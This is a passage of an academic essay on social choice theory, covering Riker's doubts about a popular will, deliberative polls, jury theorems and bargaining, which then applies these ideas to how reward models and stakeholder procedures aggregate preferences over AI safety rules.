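Discussion can matter as much under unanimity, the rule that bargainers rely on. List illustrates this with a jury of twelve that can convict only if all twelve vote guilty. Each juror has a private clue that is right 70 per cent of the time. If all vote according to their clues, they convict an innocent person less than once in a million trials.

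A juror whose clue points to innocence may reason that her vote matters only if the other eleven have voted guilty. In that case eleven of the twelve clues point to guilt, which, starting from even odds, makes the defendant more than 99.9 per cent likely to be guilty. She therefore votes guilty against her own clue. If every juror reasons this way, a unanimous verdict is no longer evidence that their clues agreed.

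If the jurors share their clues before voting, and all would convict at the same level of certainty, none has a reason to hide anything. This suggests that Riker's exception for near-unanimous votes should cover only cases where people have had a reason to say what they think. Bargainers have less reason to be frank than jurors, because they want different outcomes.

### How discussion might line up preferences

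Dryzek and List expect discussion to lead people to agree on what they are disagreeing about, which is called meta-agreement in the literature, rather than on what to do. List drew this distinction in *Two Concepts of Agreement*.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) use a choice between sources of electricity in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* to explain how meta-agreement could come about. People may realise while talking that the dispute is mainly about cost against the environment. They may then learn where each option falls on that scale: coal is cheap and dirty, natural gas is cleaner and more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. Finally, each person picks a favourite point on the scale and ranks the options accordingly. Someone who cares mostly about the environment will rank wind first, gas second and coal last.

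Large groups almost never have perfectly single-peaked preferences, so List and colleagues measure how close they come. They find the order of options along a line on which the most people have single-peaked rankings. The score is the share of people who fit that order. The three groups choosing among A, B and C together score two thirds, because no order fits more than two of them. This is the lowest possible score with three options if nobody is indifferent between options. The minimum is one third with four options and about 13 per cent with five.

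A higher score makes cycles less likely but does not rule them out. Suppose 49 of 100 voters rank the rules A, B, C, another 49 rank them B, C, A, and the last 2 rank them C, A, B. If the rules are lined up in the order A, B, C, 98 per cent of voters have single-peaked preferences. Yet A beats B by 51 to 49, B beats C by 98 to 2, and C beats A by 51 to 49.

### Evidence from Deliberative Polls

List and colleagues tested the idea with data from Deliberative Polls, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed with colleagues. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, send the participants balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. The participants discuss the issue in small groups with neutral moderators, question panels of experts and policy makers, and then answer the survey questions again.

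The study covered thirteen issues from nine polls with 132 to 343 participants each. Six of the polls were for Texas electricity companies and asked people to rank policies for meeting demand. Three of these also asked people to rank broader goals, such as low cost and environmental quality. The other issues were Australia's choice of head of state, the future of the British monarchy, and, in New Haven, Connecticut, the airport and the sharing of property taxes.

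The table groups the issues by how much public attention List and colleagues judged they had received beforehand. The last two columns divide participants by how much they knew about the issue at the end, and leave out three of the Texas polls, which had too few factual questions.

| Public attention | Number of issues | Average score before | Average score after | Change among the better informed | Change among the less informed |
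|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 49% | 63% | +21 points | +13 points |
| Moderate | 3 | 31% | 42% | +13 points | +10 points |
| High | 3 | 75% | 74% | +8 points | −11 points |

The score rose by an average of 10 points across all thirteen issues. The largest rise, from 52 to 80 per cent, was on property taxes in New Haven, where the options could be ordered naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing.

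Growing agreement does not fully explain this. First choices became more evenly split among the options on nine of the thirteen issues, so people usually agreed less about what to do.

An experiment within the New Haven poll helps show that the discussion was responsible. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed taxes first. In each group, most or all of the rise on taxes came while that group was discussing taxes.

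### Objections to the single-peakedness claim

All thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the weekend, so these polls could not show deliberation ending a cycle. List and colleagues count an option that ties with a rival as a Condorcet winner, but that still rules out a cycle at the top. The result is modest evidence that cycles are rare on policies too, at least when organisers offer three to five options on one issue. But it also means the case for deliberation as a remedy depends on the link between higher scores and a lower chance of cycles.

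Deliberation in the polls also helped least on the issues that people already cared about. Riker had conceded that shared discussion could produce consistent majorities, but he expected this only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues answer that an issue can be important without being in the news, and that people have already discussed the prominent issues in everyday life. Their adjusted figures fit the second point poorly. On a scale from 0, the lowest possible score, to 1, perfectly single-peaked, the high-attention issues started at 0.27 and the low-attention issues at 0.23. After the weekend, the low-attention issues had reached 0.44, while the high-attention issues stood at 0.25, despite having plenty of room to improve. The study included only three high-attention issues, too few to show whether the pattern holds more generally, but discussion may help least in disputes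 over prominent AI rules.

Another objection, which List and colleagues attribute to Aldred, is that participants may copy the rankings of politicians they trust. If elites' preferences are already single-peaked, copying them would raise the score without anyone thinking about the issue. On every issue with enough data to compare, scores rose more among people who knew more at the end, which suggests that learning played a part. But this evidence is indirect, because the organisers measured knowledge with five to twelve factual questions, and people who learn facts quickly may also quickly learn where their party stands.

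People can also agree on what a dispute is about without having single-peaked preferences. Someone might accept that electricity policy is a choice between cost and the environment, and that gas lies between coal and wind, but rank gas last because it is neither really cheap nor really clean. Agreement on the question leads to single-peaked preferences only if people also see the middle option as a compromise.

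Many disputes also have more than one dimension, and Aldred and others have objected that people cannot always reduce them to one. The packages of provisions X and Y show what can happen when they don't. List replies that weaker conditions than single-peakedness also prevent cycles. For example, Sen showed in 1966 that it is enough if, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. It is harder to explain why discussion would produce these weaker patterns, since they don't correspond to any shared idea of what the dispute is about.

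Open discussion might even add dimensions of disagreement. The successful manipulators Riker described raised new issues in debate to split a majority. David van Mill has argued that a discussion open enough to be fair may leave people with preferences that still cycle, and that restricting it enough to prevent cycles may mean no longer treating them as free and equal.

The effect also depends on how willing people are to listen. List describes a model by Juan Perote-Peña and Ashley Piggins in which people can be persuaded only by others whose rankings are similar to their own. If the rankings have to be almost identical, nobody learns anything. If people are more open, discussion followed by a vote can lead the group to the right answer, but only when someone has carefully arranged who talks to whom and in what order. In 2021 Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy published computer simulations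 of deliberation in which people were biased to varying degrees towards their own opinions. When the bias was strong, discussion tended to create inconsistent group preferences instead of removing them.

It is also uncertain how much a weekend's discussion among a few hundred people can show about an electorate. Mackie, who thinks cycles are rare anyway, doubts that public debate on a pending question changes many minds directly. List leaves open whether the effect would carry over to a whole country, even one that held a national day of deliberation like the one Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin have proposed.

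The polls raise a further difficulty for finding the popular will in a vote, because the Condorcet winner changed during the weekend on eight of the thirteen issues. Before the Australian poll, participants preferred a republic with a directly elected president to the other options. Afterwards they preferred a president appointed by parliament, the proposal in the 1999 referendum. People in the original sample who did not attend still preferred a directly elected president when interviewed again, as did a separate national sample questioned just after the referendum.

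The referendum offered voters only the appointed president or the Queen, and they kept the Queen. The option the wider public preferred to both was not on the ballot. No majority cycled at any stage, but the result still depended on who wrote the question. A populist would also have to decide whether the popular will was what Australians wanted at the time of the referendum or what they would have wanted after a weekend of discussion.

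## Whether the absence of a popular will would give bargaining authority

Suppose Riker was right that there is no popular will for a vote to express. This could be true despite the evidence that majorities seldom cycle. Ingham points out that surveys cover only a handful of parties or candidates, whereas a legislature that sets tax rates or divides a budget chooses among infinitely many options. In such cases, the theorems of Plott and McKelvey imply that every option would very probably lose a majority vote to some other option, and nobody can check this by asking people about every pair. Mackie cites laboratory committees that settled on a decision as evidence against these theorems, but Ingham replies that a committee can stop changing its decision while a majority of its members would still prefer something else. A rule that sets both a spending limit and the hours between human checks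 is a choice of this kind, so Riker may well be right about it.

### Whether Riker's own fallback survives

Riker thought that elections would still be useful without a popular will, because they let citizens remove officials. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, recounts that the legal philosopher Jules Coleman presented a paper critical of Riker at a 1985 California Institute of Technology conference held partly to celebrate Riker's work. The next year, in *Democracy and Social Choice*, Coleman and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued that Riker's liberalism may fare no better than populism, because if votes are meaningless, so is a vote to remove an official.

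If majority preferences among three candidates cycle, each candidate would lose a two-way vote to one of the others. An official could then govern well and lose her seat because the rival who beats her stands, or govern badly and keep it because only the other rival does.

Riker's condition is also very easy to satisfy. Ingham imagines an election in which the incumbent leaves only if a challenger wins a majority and a hundred dice then all come up six. Voters can remove officials under this rule, but no official would fear it. One could instead require that any majority be able to guarantee an incumbent's removal. But Ingham then imagines a country where only members of a privileged class run for office. They all favour the same policies, which nobody outside the class supports, and they care more about those policies than about staying in office. A majority can remove any of them, but the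 successor will favour the same policies. Riker cannot object that these policies ignore what citizens want, because he rejects the idea of a popular will.

Dowding replies on Riker's behalf that bad officials need only be more likely to lose than good ones, and this reply can work even when majorities cycle. Suppose an official would lose to one rival by 45 per cent to 55 and beat another by 55 to 45, and each rival is equally likely to stand. A scandal would cost her 10 points against either, so she would always lose after one but survive half the time if she behaved well. She therefore has a strong reason to behave, although her fate still depends partly on who stands. Dowding adds that corrupt politicians will imitate honest ones to win re-election, and that some electoral systems punish misconduct more reliably than others. *The power of the multitude* defends elections without assuming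 that voters are reliable judges, arguing that competitive elections, universal suffrage and discretionary state power disable some of the means by which elites entrench themselves.

Dowding's reply assumes that votes carry some information, and anyone who uses Riker's premise to argue for bargaining must accept or reject that assumption. If they reject it, elected officials have no better claim to write the rules than a referendum has, which eliminates both as alternatives to bargaining. If they accept it, Riker's liberalism survives, but the premise no longer shows that a vote on the rules themselves would be worthless.

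### Votes as evidence

Even if majorities cycle, voting has other defences. Levmore argues in *Public Choice Defended* that the outcome of a majority vote could always win a majority's support, whereas dictators are almost sure to impose rules that no majority would support. This is a low standard, since in the chain of votes from (8, 8) to (0, 0), the last rule won a majority against (11, 0) even though all three groups preferred (8, 8).

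Coleman and Ferejohn replied, more ambitiously, that a populist can treat a vote as evidence of the popular will. On this view the popular will exists independently of the vote, each ballot records a citizen's judgement about it, and the result can be wrong, as a jury's verdict can. They allowed that some questions have no correct answer. On those, people only need to agree on a convention for deciding.

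The philosopher Joshua Cohen developed the idea in *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy* (1986). Schwartzberg sets out its three elements. First, there is a standard of correct decisions independent of current opinion and the result of any vote. Second, votes express beliefs about what that standard requires, not personal preferences. Third, citizens adjust their beliefs partly in response to what others believe. Cohen's own standard included equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

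Condorcet, who described majority cycles, also gave a reason to trust votes of this kind. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. The table gives this chance for a vote on whether rule A or rule C would lead to fewer serious accidents.

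| Number of voters | Each voter is right 60% of the time | Each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The theorem therefore counts against majority voting when voters are more often wrong than right, as Mackie thinks they surely sometimes are. It also assumes that voters judge independently. If each of the three groups relies on its own single analysis, and each analysis has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right only 65 per cent of the time, even if millions of people vote. Hawthorne's *Voting in Search of the Public Good* uses more robust versions of the theorem to argue that at least some ballots serve to identify the policy that will best promote the public good.

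Bargaining has no good counterpart to this argument. In a vote, individual errors can cancel out because each ballot is a separate judgement on the same question. A bargaining formula takes each group's valuation as given, so if group 2 dislikes A only because it has overestimated the risk of accidents, the formula treats the mistake as a preference. Requiring unanimity makes a verdict more trustworthy, but it also makes one less likely. If three independent judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, they are right in 77 per cent of the cases where they all agree, but they all agree in only 28 per cent of cases.

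The epistemic view doesn't apply to questions that have no correct answer. If the groups agree on the accident figures but disagree about who should pay for the accidents, adding voters won't correct anybody's mistake. The view also doesn't refute Riker by itself. As Mackie points out, a follower of Riker could accept that there is a right answer and still hold that agenda control and strategic voting hide what voters believe about it.

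Mackie also doubts that we value a voting rule for its accuracy. If most people are reasonably mistaken about a difficult question and a small minority is right by luck, he would not want the rule to let the minority decide. Schwartzberg would keep the idea that citizens vote on their judgements but drop the independent standard of correctness. This is less demanding of voters, but Rousseau could then no longer assure outvoted citizens that the result shows they were mistaken.

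### Alternation, control and reasons

In 1983 the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that cycling is good for democracy. He thought majorities would cycle often in a society where people's work, religion and politics divide them along different lines. Someone who loses on an issue could then hope to win on it later, and would have a reason to accept the result for now. If the cycle among the three groups puts each rule in force a third of the time, their average utilities are 12, 8.3 and 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery gives them 13.8, 8.3 and 5.5, so alternation can share the gains about as evenly as a bargaining formula does. Under unanimity, whichever rule the groups adopt first stays in force, so the losers can't hope to win later.

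Mackie poses a dilemma for Miller. If any minority can come back and win on the same issue, policy can end up anywhere, including where most people detest it, and this would undermine a regime more than the hope of a comeback would support it. If voters look ahead, outcomes stay near the centre of opinion, as Miller had argued, and a minority far from the centre hardly ever wins. Mackie adds that majorities can alternate without any cycle. He seems right about large electorates. The case of three solid blocs and three rules is more favourable to Miller, because the cycle is real and none of the outcomes is extreme. Even there, accepting Miller's argument means giving up any expectation that policy will be stable.

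Ingham looks for the authority of voting in the power that citizens hold, whatever the outcomes are. In an assembly of citizens that decides by majority, any majority can block any proposal, even if its members' preferences are part of a cycle. Without a popular will, he argues, citizens who can only elect officials are like a taxi passenger with contradictory wishes. A passenger controls the destination only if the driver goes where she wants, so this one controls nothing. Members of an assembly are like a driver with contradictory wishes, who may go round in circles but still controls the taxi.

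Each of the three groups belongs to two of the three possible two-group majorities, so each has a share of this power. Ingham concedes that such control may not be worth having, because the resulting laws may have little to do with what people prefer. He tentatively suggests that its value lies in citizens holding it equally. Negotiators who must all sign an agreement have more power than voters to block a rule and less power to replace one. If a designer applies a formula to utilities he has estimated himself, the groups have no power, because nothing they do affects the result.

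Authority could also come from the reasons given for a decision. In *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice* (2015), Patty and Penn describe Riker's interpretation of the theorems as controversial. In *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), they argue that governing means making trade-offs between conflicting goals, and that legitimate government requires explaining those trade-offs. They prove that at least one choice can always be suitably explained, though not every choice can be.

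The three rules illustrate the idea if explanations have to appeal to majority preference. A defender of A can say that it beats B, and that C is no better a choice because it loses to B. Likewise, a defender of B can say that it beats C and that A loses to C, and a defender of C can say that it beats A and that B loses to A. Rule D can't be defended this way because it gives 40 to group 3 and only 1 to each of the other groups, so it loses to A, B and C.

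This account gives up the idea that there is one right decision. It also favours neither voting nor bargaining, because the principle could just as well be to choose the largest product of gains, in which case A would be the justifiable rule. Anyone who applies a bargaining formula can therefore claim this kind of legitimacy, but must state the principle openly and be ready to defend it.

### What would make a bargain binding

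An agreement binds people because each of them has accepted it. When two firms sign a contract, nobody asks what they want as a single body. Buchanan and Tullock also started from individual consent, and under unanimity, their benchmark rule, nobody has to bear a cost they have not accepted. Riker's argument is about combining many people's preferences into one, so it doesn't undermine authority based on consent. Carroll uses Buchanan and Tullock's ideas about consent to question whether populism and liberalism have to be opposites, since a law that everyone has accepted is what the people want and overrides nobody.

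If Riker was right, this is a real advantage for bargaining, but only if every person has a veto. Ingham notes that when there are at least as many options as people, all but one person may prefer the same alternative to whichever option the group chooses. Suppose 100 people rank 100 rules. The first person ranks them in order from 1 to 100, the second starts at rule 2 and puts rule 1 last, the third starts at rule 3 and puts rule 2 last, and so on. Then 99 people prefer rule 1 to rule 2, 99 prefer rule 2 to rule 3, and so on up to rule 100, which 99 people prefer to rule 1. A procedure that lets 99 people change the rule could therefore cycle forever.

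People can also consent to voting. Because reaching unanimity takes so much effort, the members of a group could agree unanimously to decide some matters by majority, as Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged. A referendum held under such an agreement would rest on consent as much as a negotiated rule does.

A more serious difficulty is that the parties to most political bargains are groups, and a group cannot consent in the way a person can. Suppose group 2 contains three factions whose preferences among A, B and C together form a cycle. The group's ranking of B, C, A and its value of 12 for rule B then depend on the procedure it uses to instruct its negotiator. If a nation has no popular will, it is hard to see why group 2 should have one. Ingham's argument about legislators also applies to negotiators, since without some account of what the group wants, nobody can say whether a negotiator's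 signature reflects it. The only way to avoid this difficulty is to make every individual a party to the bargain, which gives each of them a veto.

### Why a formula's output is not consent

An outcome calculated by formula has a weaker claim to consent than one reached by negotiators. Suppose an arbitrator calculates the Nash solution for the three fixed rules and announces rule A. Groups 2 and 3 both prefer C, and they have signed nothing. Even if they would have agreed to A had they bargained rationally, which the laboratory results make doubtful, that would not bind them. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued, in a reply to John Rawls, that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Someone who would have bought a house at a fair price does not owe the seller the money.

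An arbitrator who treats the output of a formula as the parties' agreement makes a mistake very similar to that of the populists Riker attacked, who treated the output of a voting method as the will of the people.

The groups could agree in advance to accept whatever a formula selects, and the result would then rest on their real consent. But since each formula selects a different group's favourite, they would first have to bargain over the formula. They might find agreement easier if they did not yet know which formula would favour them, but without that knowledge they could just as easily choose voting. Mackie suggests that, without knowing which voter she would be, a person would choose a voting rule that counts everyone equally and picks an outcome near the centre of opinion.

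Without consent, the arbitrator has to argue that the formula is fair. For the Nash formula, the arbitrator has to explain why proportional changes in the groups' gains should decide the matter, and why one group's gain may make up for another's loss. The argument might succeed, but Riker's scepticism about voting does not support it.

Levmore observes that people who learn about voting paradoxes now often propose an auction, with real money or equal allowances of points, whereas earlier generations would have proposed a point system. He agrees with Mackie that economists and political scientists are too quick to suggest that markets solve the problem. It is similarly tempting to suggest that replacing ballots with a formula based on utilities would solve it.

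### Which procedure the premise favours

The absence of a popular will does not by itself favour bargaining or voting. It removes one reason for voting, but others remain. Votes can still provide evidence about matters of fact, give losers a chance to win later, give citizens power over the law, and be part of a process in which decisions are backed by reasons. A bargained rule still has the authority of consent if the people bound by it have actually accepted it. Otherwise, bargaining needs a separate argument that its axioms are fair.

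The absence of a popular will would favour bargaining only for someone who thinks collective decisions must rest on either a popular will or the consent of everyone they bind. That person should prefer real agreement among individuals to any vote, and to any formula those individuals have not accepted. But the same standard applies if the three groups cannot agree, because the AI system then stays switched off and none of them has consented to that either.

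## Voting and bargaining in the setting of AI rules

Developers already combine many people's preferences when they train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then adjusts the chatbot towards answers with higher scores. People often disagree about which answer is better, but each answer gets only one score, so training the reward model settles their disagreements much as a voting method would.

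### Reward models and the Borda count

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the method behaves like a Borda count. Most reward models assume that the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices as closely as possible.

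If the data cover every pair of answers and each answer can have any score, then at the best fit an answer's average predicted win rate against the others equals its actual win rate. Otherwise, raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so the scores rank the answers by their actual win rates. This is the Borda order, because Borda points count how often voters place an option above another.

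A reward model can lose information about majority preferences, as an example from Mackie shows. Four of nine voters rank the options X, Y, Z, three rank them Z, Y, X, and two rank them Y, Z, X. If the options are answers and the voters are annotators, Y wins 11 of its 18 comparisons and X and Z win 8 each. The reward model that best fits these comparisons scores Y at about 0.45 and the other two at 0. It picks the Condorcet winner here, but it predicts an even split between X and Z, although five of the nine annotators prefer Z.

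Many developers first replace each split verdict with the majority's choice, treating the minority's choices as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting method to one that ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which gives the order Y, Z, X.

When the three groups choose among rules A, B and C, each rule wins half of its comparisons, so a reward model trained on all the comparisons gives the three equal scores. But Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same three rankings to show that the result depends on which pairs the annotators see. A gets the highest score if nobody compares A with C, B if nobody compares A with B, and C if nobody compares B with C. An agenda setter gets the same winners by leaving those pairs out of the voting.

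Near-duplicates also break the tie. Chatbots often produce the same answer in several wordings. Suppose C appears twice and annotators split evenly between the two versions. B now wins five ninths of its comparisons, each version of C wins half and A wins four ninths, so B gets the highest score. Nobody's opinion has changed, but B benefits because it beats C and is now compared with it twice. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) cites earlier work that fixes this problem by weighting the comparisons differently in training.

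Hollender and Kraiczy study unanimity, the least controversial of Arrow's conditions, treating written principles such as helpfulness and honesty as the voters. The Borda count satisfies unanimity, but a real reward model may not, because it calculates scores from features of the text and so cannot give each answer whatever score fits best. Earlier work had shown that a reward model that adds up weighted features can score one answer above another even when every principle favours the second. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible models, including simple neural networks of any fixed width, can fail in the same way. Common kinds of comparison, and comparisons between very different answers, have the most influence on the fit, so training may get a comparison between two similar answers wrong even when all the principles agree on it. For the simplest models, they can guarantee unanimity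 under idealised conditions by spreading the comparisons evenly over all the ways in which answers can differ.

### Cycles in feedback data

Scores always put answers in order, so no reward model can reproduce a majority cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if majorities don't cycle, some set of scores matches every majority verdict. They also prove that cycles are almost certain when there are many answers, in a model where three or more people each fill a ranking from the top by drawing answers at random, with larger-weighted answers more likely to come early.

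When all the weights are equal, three people who rank three answers at random produce a cycle one time in 18. A list of 300 answers can be split into 100 separate groups of three, and the chance that none of these groups cycles is about 0.3 per cent. The chance of avoiding a cycle altogether is smaller still, because many other groups of three could also cycle.

The model overstates how often elections cycle, because it lets tastes vary at random around the weights instead of lining up along a shared question, such as cost against the environment. Only one of the 253 national elections that Barbaro and Kurella studied lacked a Condorcet winner. Cycles are more likely in feedback data, however, because there may be hundreds of possible answers and only a few people judging them. A cycle somewhere in a long list matters less if one answer beats all the others, but Liu and colleagues show that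 such an answer also becomes rare as the list grows. With three people, the probability that one exists roughly halves each time the number of answers quadruples.

Pásztor and colleagues measured how often majority preferences cycle, using a public collection of dialogues in which people had scored answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a separate reward model for each attribute, counting simpler and shorter answers as better, and treated the five models as voters. For each prompt, the models compared 20 answers from four chatbots, pair by pair. Majorities cycled on 57 per cent of the prompts.

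That is far more than in elections but far less than chance would produce. If five voters ranked 20 answers at random, about 79 of the 1,140 groups of three would cycle on average, and hardly any prompt would be free of cycles. Most of the affected prompts had fewer than ten cycles, though a few had more than a thousand. The result is weak evidence of how often human majorities cycle, because the voters were models of five qualities and their accuracy in predicting people's judgements ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. It is more relevant to developers who train on a short list of written principles, since principles can conflict in the same way as these qualities.

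Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, does not use scores. It trains a chatbot whose answers people prefer to any rival's at least half the time, on average. The method is named after Nash equilibrium in game theory and is unrelated to the Nash bargaining solution, since it has no disagreement point and needs nobody's consent. If one answer beats all the others, the chatbot always gives it. If the preferences of three equal groups form a cycle over answers A, B and C, the chatbot gives each answer a third of the time. If the groups instead make up 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the population, it gives A 50 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 30 per cent, so group 2 sees its favourite less often than the smaller group 3 does.

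A cycle in majority preferences over a chatbot's answers may do little harm, because the chatbot can vary its answers and a user who dislikes one can ask for another. But a rule about when a system may act without human approval usually has to be the same for everyone.

### Bargaining with a random dictator as the fallback

David Dalrymple proposed in 2023 to settle disagreements over such rules by bargaining. In the approach he summarises in *A list of core AI safety problems*, people write a safety specification that defines, for example, what counts as a catastrophe. A powerful AI system isolated from the outside world then searches for a plan of action, and people use the plan only if a proof shows that it meets the specification. The proof would show that the probability of a catastrophe is below some limit, since nobody could rule one out.

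Dalrymple expects stakeholders to disagree about both the specification and the scientific model behind it. He would accept different versions from all of them and look for a Nash bargaining solution, with a random dictator as the disagreement point. If the talks fail, one stakeholder drawn by lot gets their favourite. He gives a moral reason, that everyone is owed a fair improvement as they themselves judge it, and a practical one, that engineers and governments need to be able to work together without hiding their goals. Neither reason depends on doubts about majority voting.

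For the three groups, a random dictator means a one-third chance each of A, B and C. Group 1's expected utility is (20 + 10 + 6)/3 = 12, group 2's is 8.3 and group 3's is 6. As the weighted totals showed earlier, no lottery over the three rules can raise one group's utility without lowering another's, so the groups have nothing to bargain over. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions are all the same one-third lottery, and the choice of formula makes no difference.

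Bargaining helps only if there is a good compromise. Suppose someone proposes rule E, which lets the system act alone only when people can undo what it does, and E is worth 15, 9 and 7 to the three groups. E is every group's second choice, so a random dictator never picks it. Yet all three groups prefer E to the random-dictator lottery, and the Nash solution is to adopt E for certain.

A random dictator has an advantage over the status quo as a fallback. In the earlier example, the Nash solution moved to group 2's favourite rule because group 2 already had a licence for a small AI system. That licence no longer matters under a random dictator, because each group's position depends only on its preferences and its chance of being the dictator. However, someone has to set those chances. If group 1 has a half chance and the others a quarter each, the expected utilities become 14, 7.5 and 6, and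 bargaining over the three rules again changes nothing.

A commenter on Dalrymple's list raised a more serious objection. Some people believe that heretics deserve eternal torture, and a powerful AI system could be very good at hurting people. Suppose 999 people each value an ordinary outcome at 10, and one fanatic wants the AI to inflict something worth −1,000,000 on each of them. The fanatic has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the dictator, so everyone else's fallback has an expected utility of about −990. They would therefore accept a deal in which the AI does something worth −900 to each of them. The more harm the fanatic wants to do, the more bargaining power he has. If the punishment were ten times worse, everyone else's fallback would drop to about −9,990.

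The objection seems to me correct about the formula, and changing the fallback doesn't fully solve the problem. If nobody builds the AI when bargaining fails, the fanatic can no longer use it to threaten anyone, but he can still veto every agreement. The others might persuade him by offering something else he wants, unless he believes that no benefit could justify an AI that leaves heretics unpunished.

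One remedy is to limit what the dictator may choose. Dalrymple's plan has safety criteria, including that the AI must not violate people's "natural boundaries", but he leaves open whether they would bind the dictator. If they did, the fanatic would lose most of his power, but whoever wrote the criteria would have made the most important decision before the bargaining began.

### Deciding what everyone can accept

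People who cannot agree on the best rule may still agree on which rules are acceptable. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, assume that each stakeholder accepts any lottery whose expected value meets their minimum standard. Using only stakeholders' yes-or-no answers to proposed lotteries, their algorithm either finds one that everyone accepts or proves that none exists.

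Suppose groups 1, 2 and 3 insist on utilities of at least 12, 8 and 5.5. Each of the three rules falls short for some group, but the one-third lottery satisfies all three groups. If group 3 raises its minimum to 6.5, no lottery over the three rules can satisfy everyone. When we again multiply the groups' utilities by 5, 12 and 17 and add them up, the minimums total 266.5, while every lottery totals 262. Choo and colleagues think people should respond to such a proof by changing the menu, for example by adding a safer way of operating the system, instead of continuing to search. Rule E would satisfy all three groups.

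A lottery over rules is less strange for AI systems than for legislation. Choo and colleagues describe a developer who sends 90 per cent of requests to a powerful but riskier model and 10 per cent to a more reliable one, which might keep the average risk within every stakeholder's limit. Their method doesn't suit a stakeholder who thinks that something must never happen, because even one case would be unacceptable, however good the average. It also doesn't determine which acceptable lottery to use, and stakeholders can overstate their minimum standards, as bargainers can overstate their reluctance.

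A research project funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) studies how to combine people's safety preferences for AI systems. In September 2026, researchers in the project published *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues), an account of collective consent. They ask people how much they value each option and which options they find acceptable. Their methods return a list of options to which society consents. The list can include every option or none, and people choose from it later by some other procedure.

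Dong and colleagues give three reasons for excluding an option.

- Too few people accept it. A fixed threshold, such as half of the voters, can test for this.
- It comes at the expense of a minority. A group can veto an option if all its members reject it and agree that it is among the worst, and larger groups can veto a larger share of the options.
- A clearly better option exists. If everyone accepts some option, for example, the list leaves out any option that someone rejects.

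Suppose each of the three groups accepts its first two choices and rejects its last. Two thirds of the voters then accept each rule, so all three rules pass a majority threshold. Under the basic veto, a third of the voters can exclude only less than a third of the options, so all three rules survive. Dong and colleagues prefer a version that compares a group's size with the number of people who accept the option. Each group is half as large as the number of people who accept its worst rule, which is enough to exclude that rule. Society therefore consents to none of the three rules, and the AI system stays switched off.

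They tested their methods on randomly generated preferences and on four sets of data from real people. The table shows the results for the real data. In the third column, the threshold of half the voters admitted an option that a minority could exclude under the basic veto. In the last column, the basic veto alone admitted an option that fewer than half of the voters accepted.

| Data | Cases | Threshold overrode a minority | Veto admitted an unpopular option |
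|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers to ethical prompts | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Priorities for kidney transplants | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Dilemmas for self-driving cars | 60 | 0 | 60 |

So each test used alone often let through options that the other would have excluded, which supports combining them. The first row is the closest to AI rules. In 175 of those 319 cases, everyone accepted at least one of the four answers, which suggests that people who disagree about the best answer often share one they can live with. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because flagging an answer as unacceptable was optional, and any answer that nobody flagged counted as accepted.

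Dong and colleagues assume that people report honestly. A group can misuse its veto by pretending that a rival option is among its worst. When E is an option, group 1 could rank it last and veto it. But groups 2 and 3 would still veto A and B, leaving only C, group 1's worst rule. Honest vetoes can do more damage in combination, as when the three groups together excluded A, B and C.

### Rules that come down to one number

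Some AI rules set numerical limits, such as how much money a system may spend in a day or how many mistakes it may make before its owner must withdraw it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose that stakeholders agree on such limits before anyone deploys a system. They recommend procedures based on the median, which limit the influence of extreme and insincere votes. Black's theorem also implies that no other number beats the median in a majority vote if preferences are single-peaked.

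Suppose seven stakeholders name the highest error rate, in per cent, that they would tolerate in a system that screens job applications: 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 2, 5 and 50. The average is 8.7, which six of the seven would find too high. The median is 2, and would still be 2 if the last person said 6 instead of 50. Four of the seven would accept a rate of 2 per cent and five would accept 1 per cent, but 0.1 per cent is the highest rate all seven would accept.

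Riker's cycles do not arise on a question like this, and voting and unanimity differ only in how many people may find the result too lax. Under unanimity, the strictest person sets the limit. Requiring wide but not universal acceptance, as Dong and colleagues' threshold could, falls between voting and unanimity.

Even when a rule sets only one number, people's preferences may not be single-peaked. Someone might want a strict safety test but prefer no test to a weak one that gives false reassurance. If enough people think this way, majority preferences can cycle.

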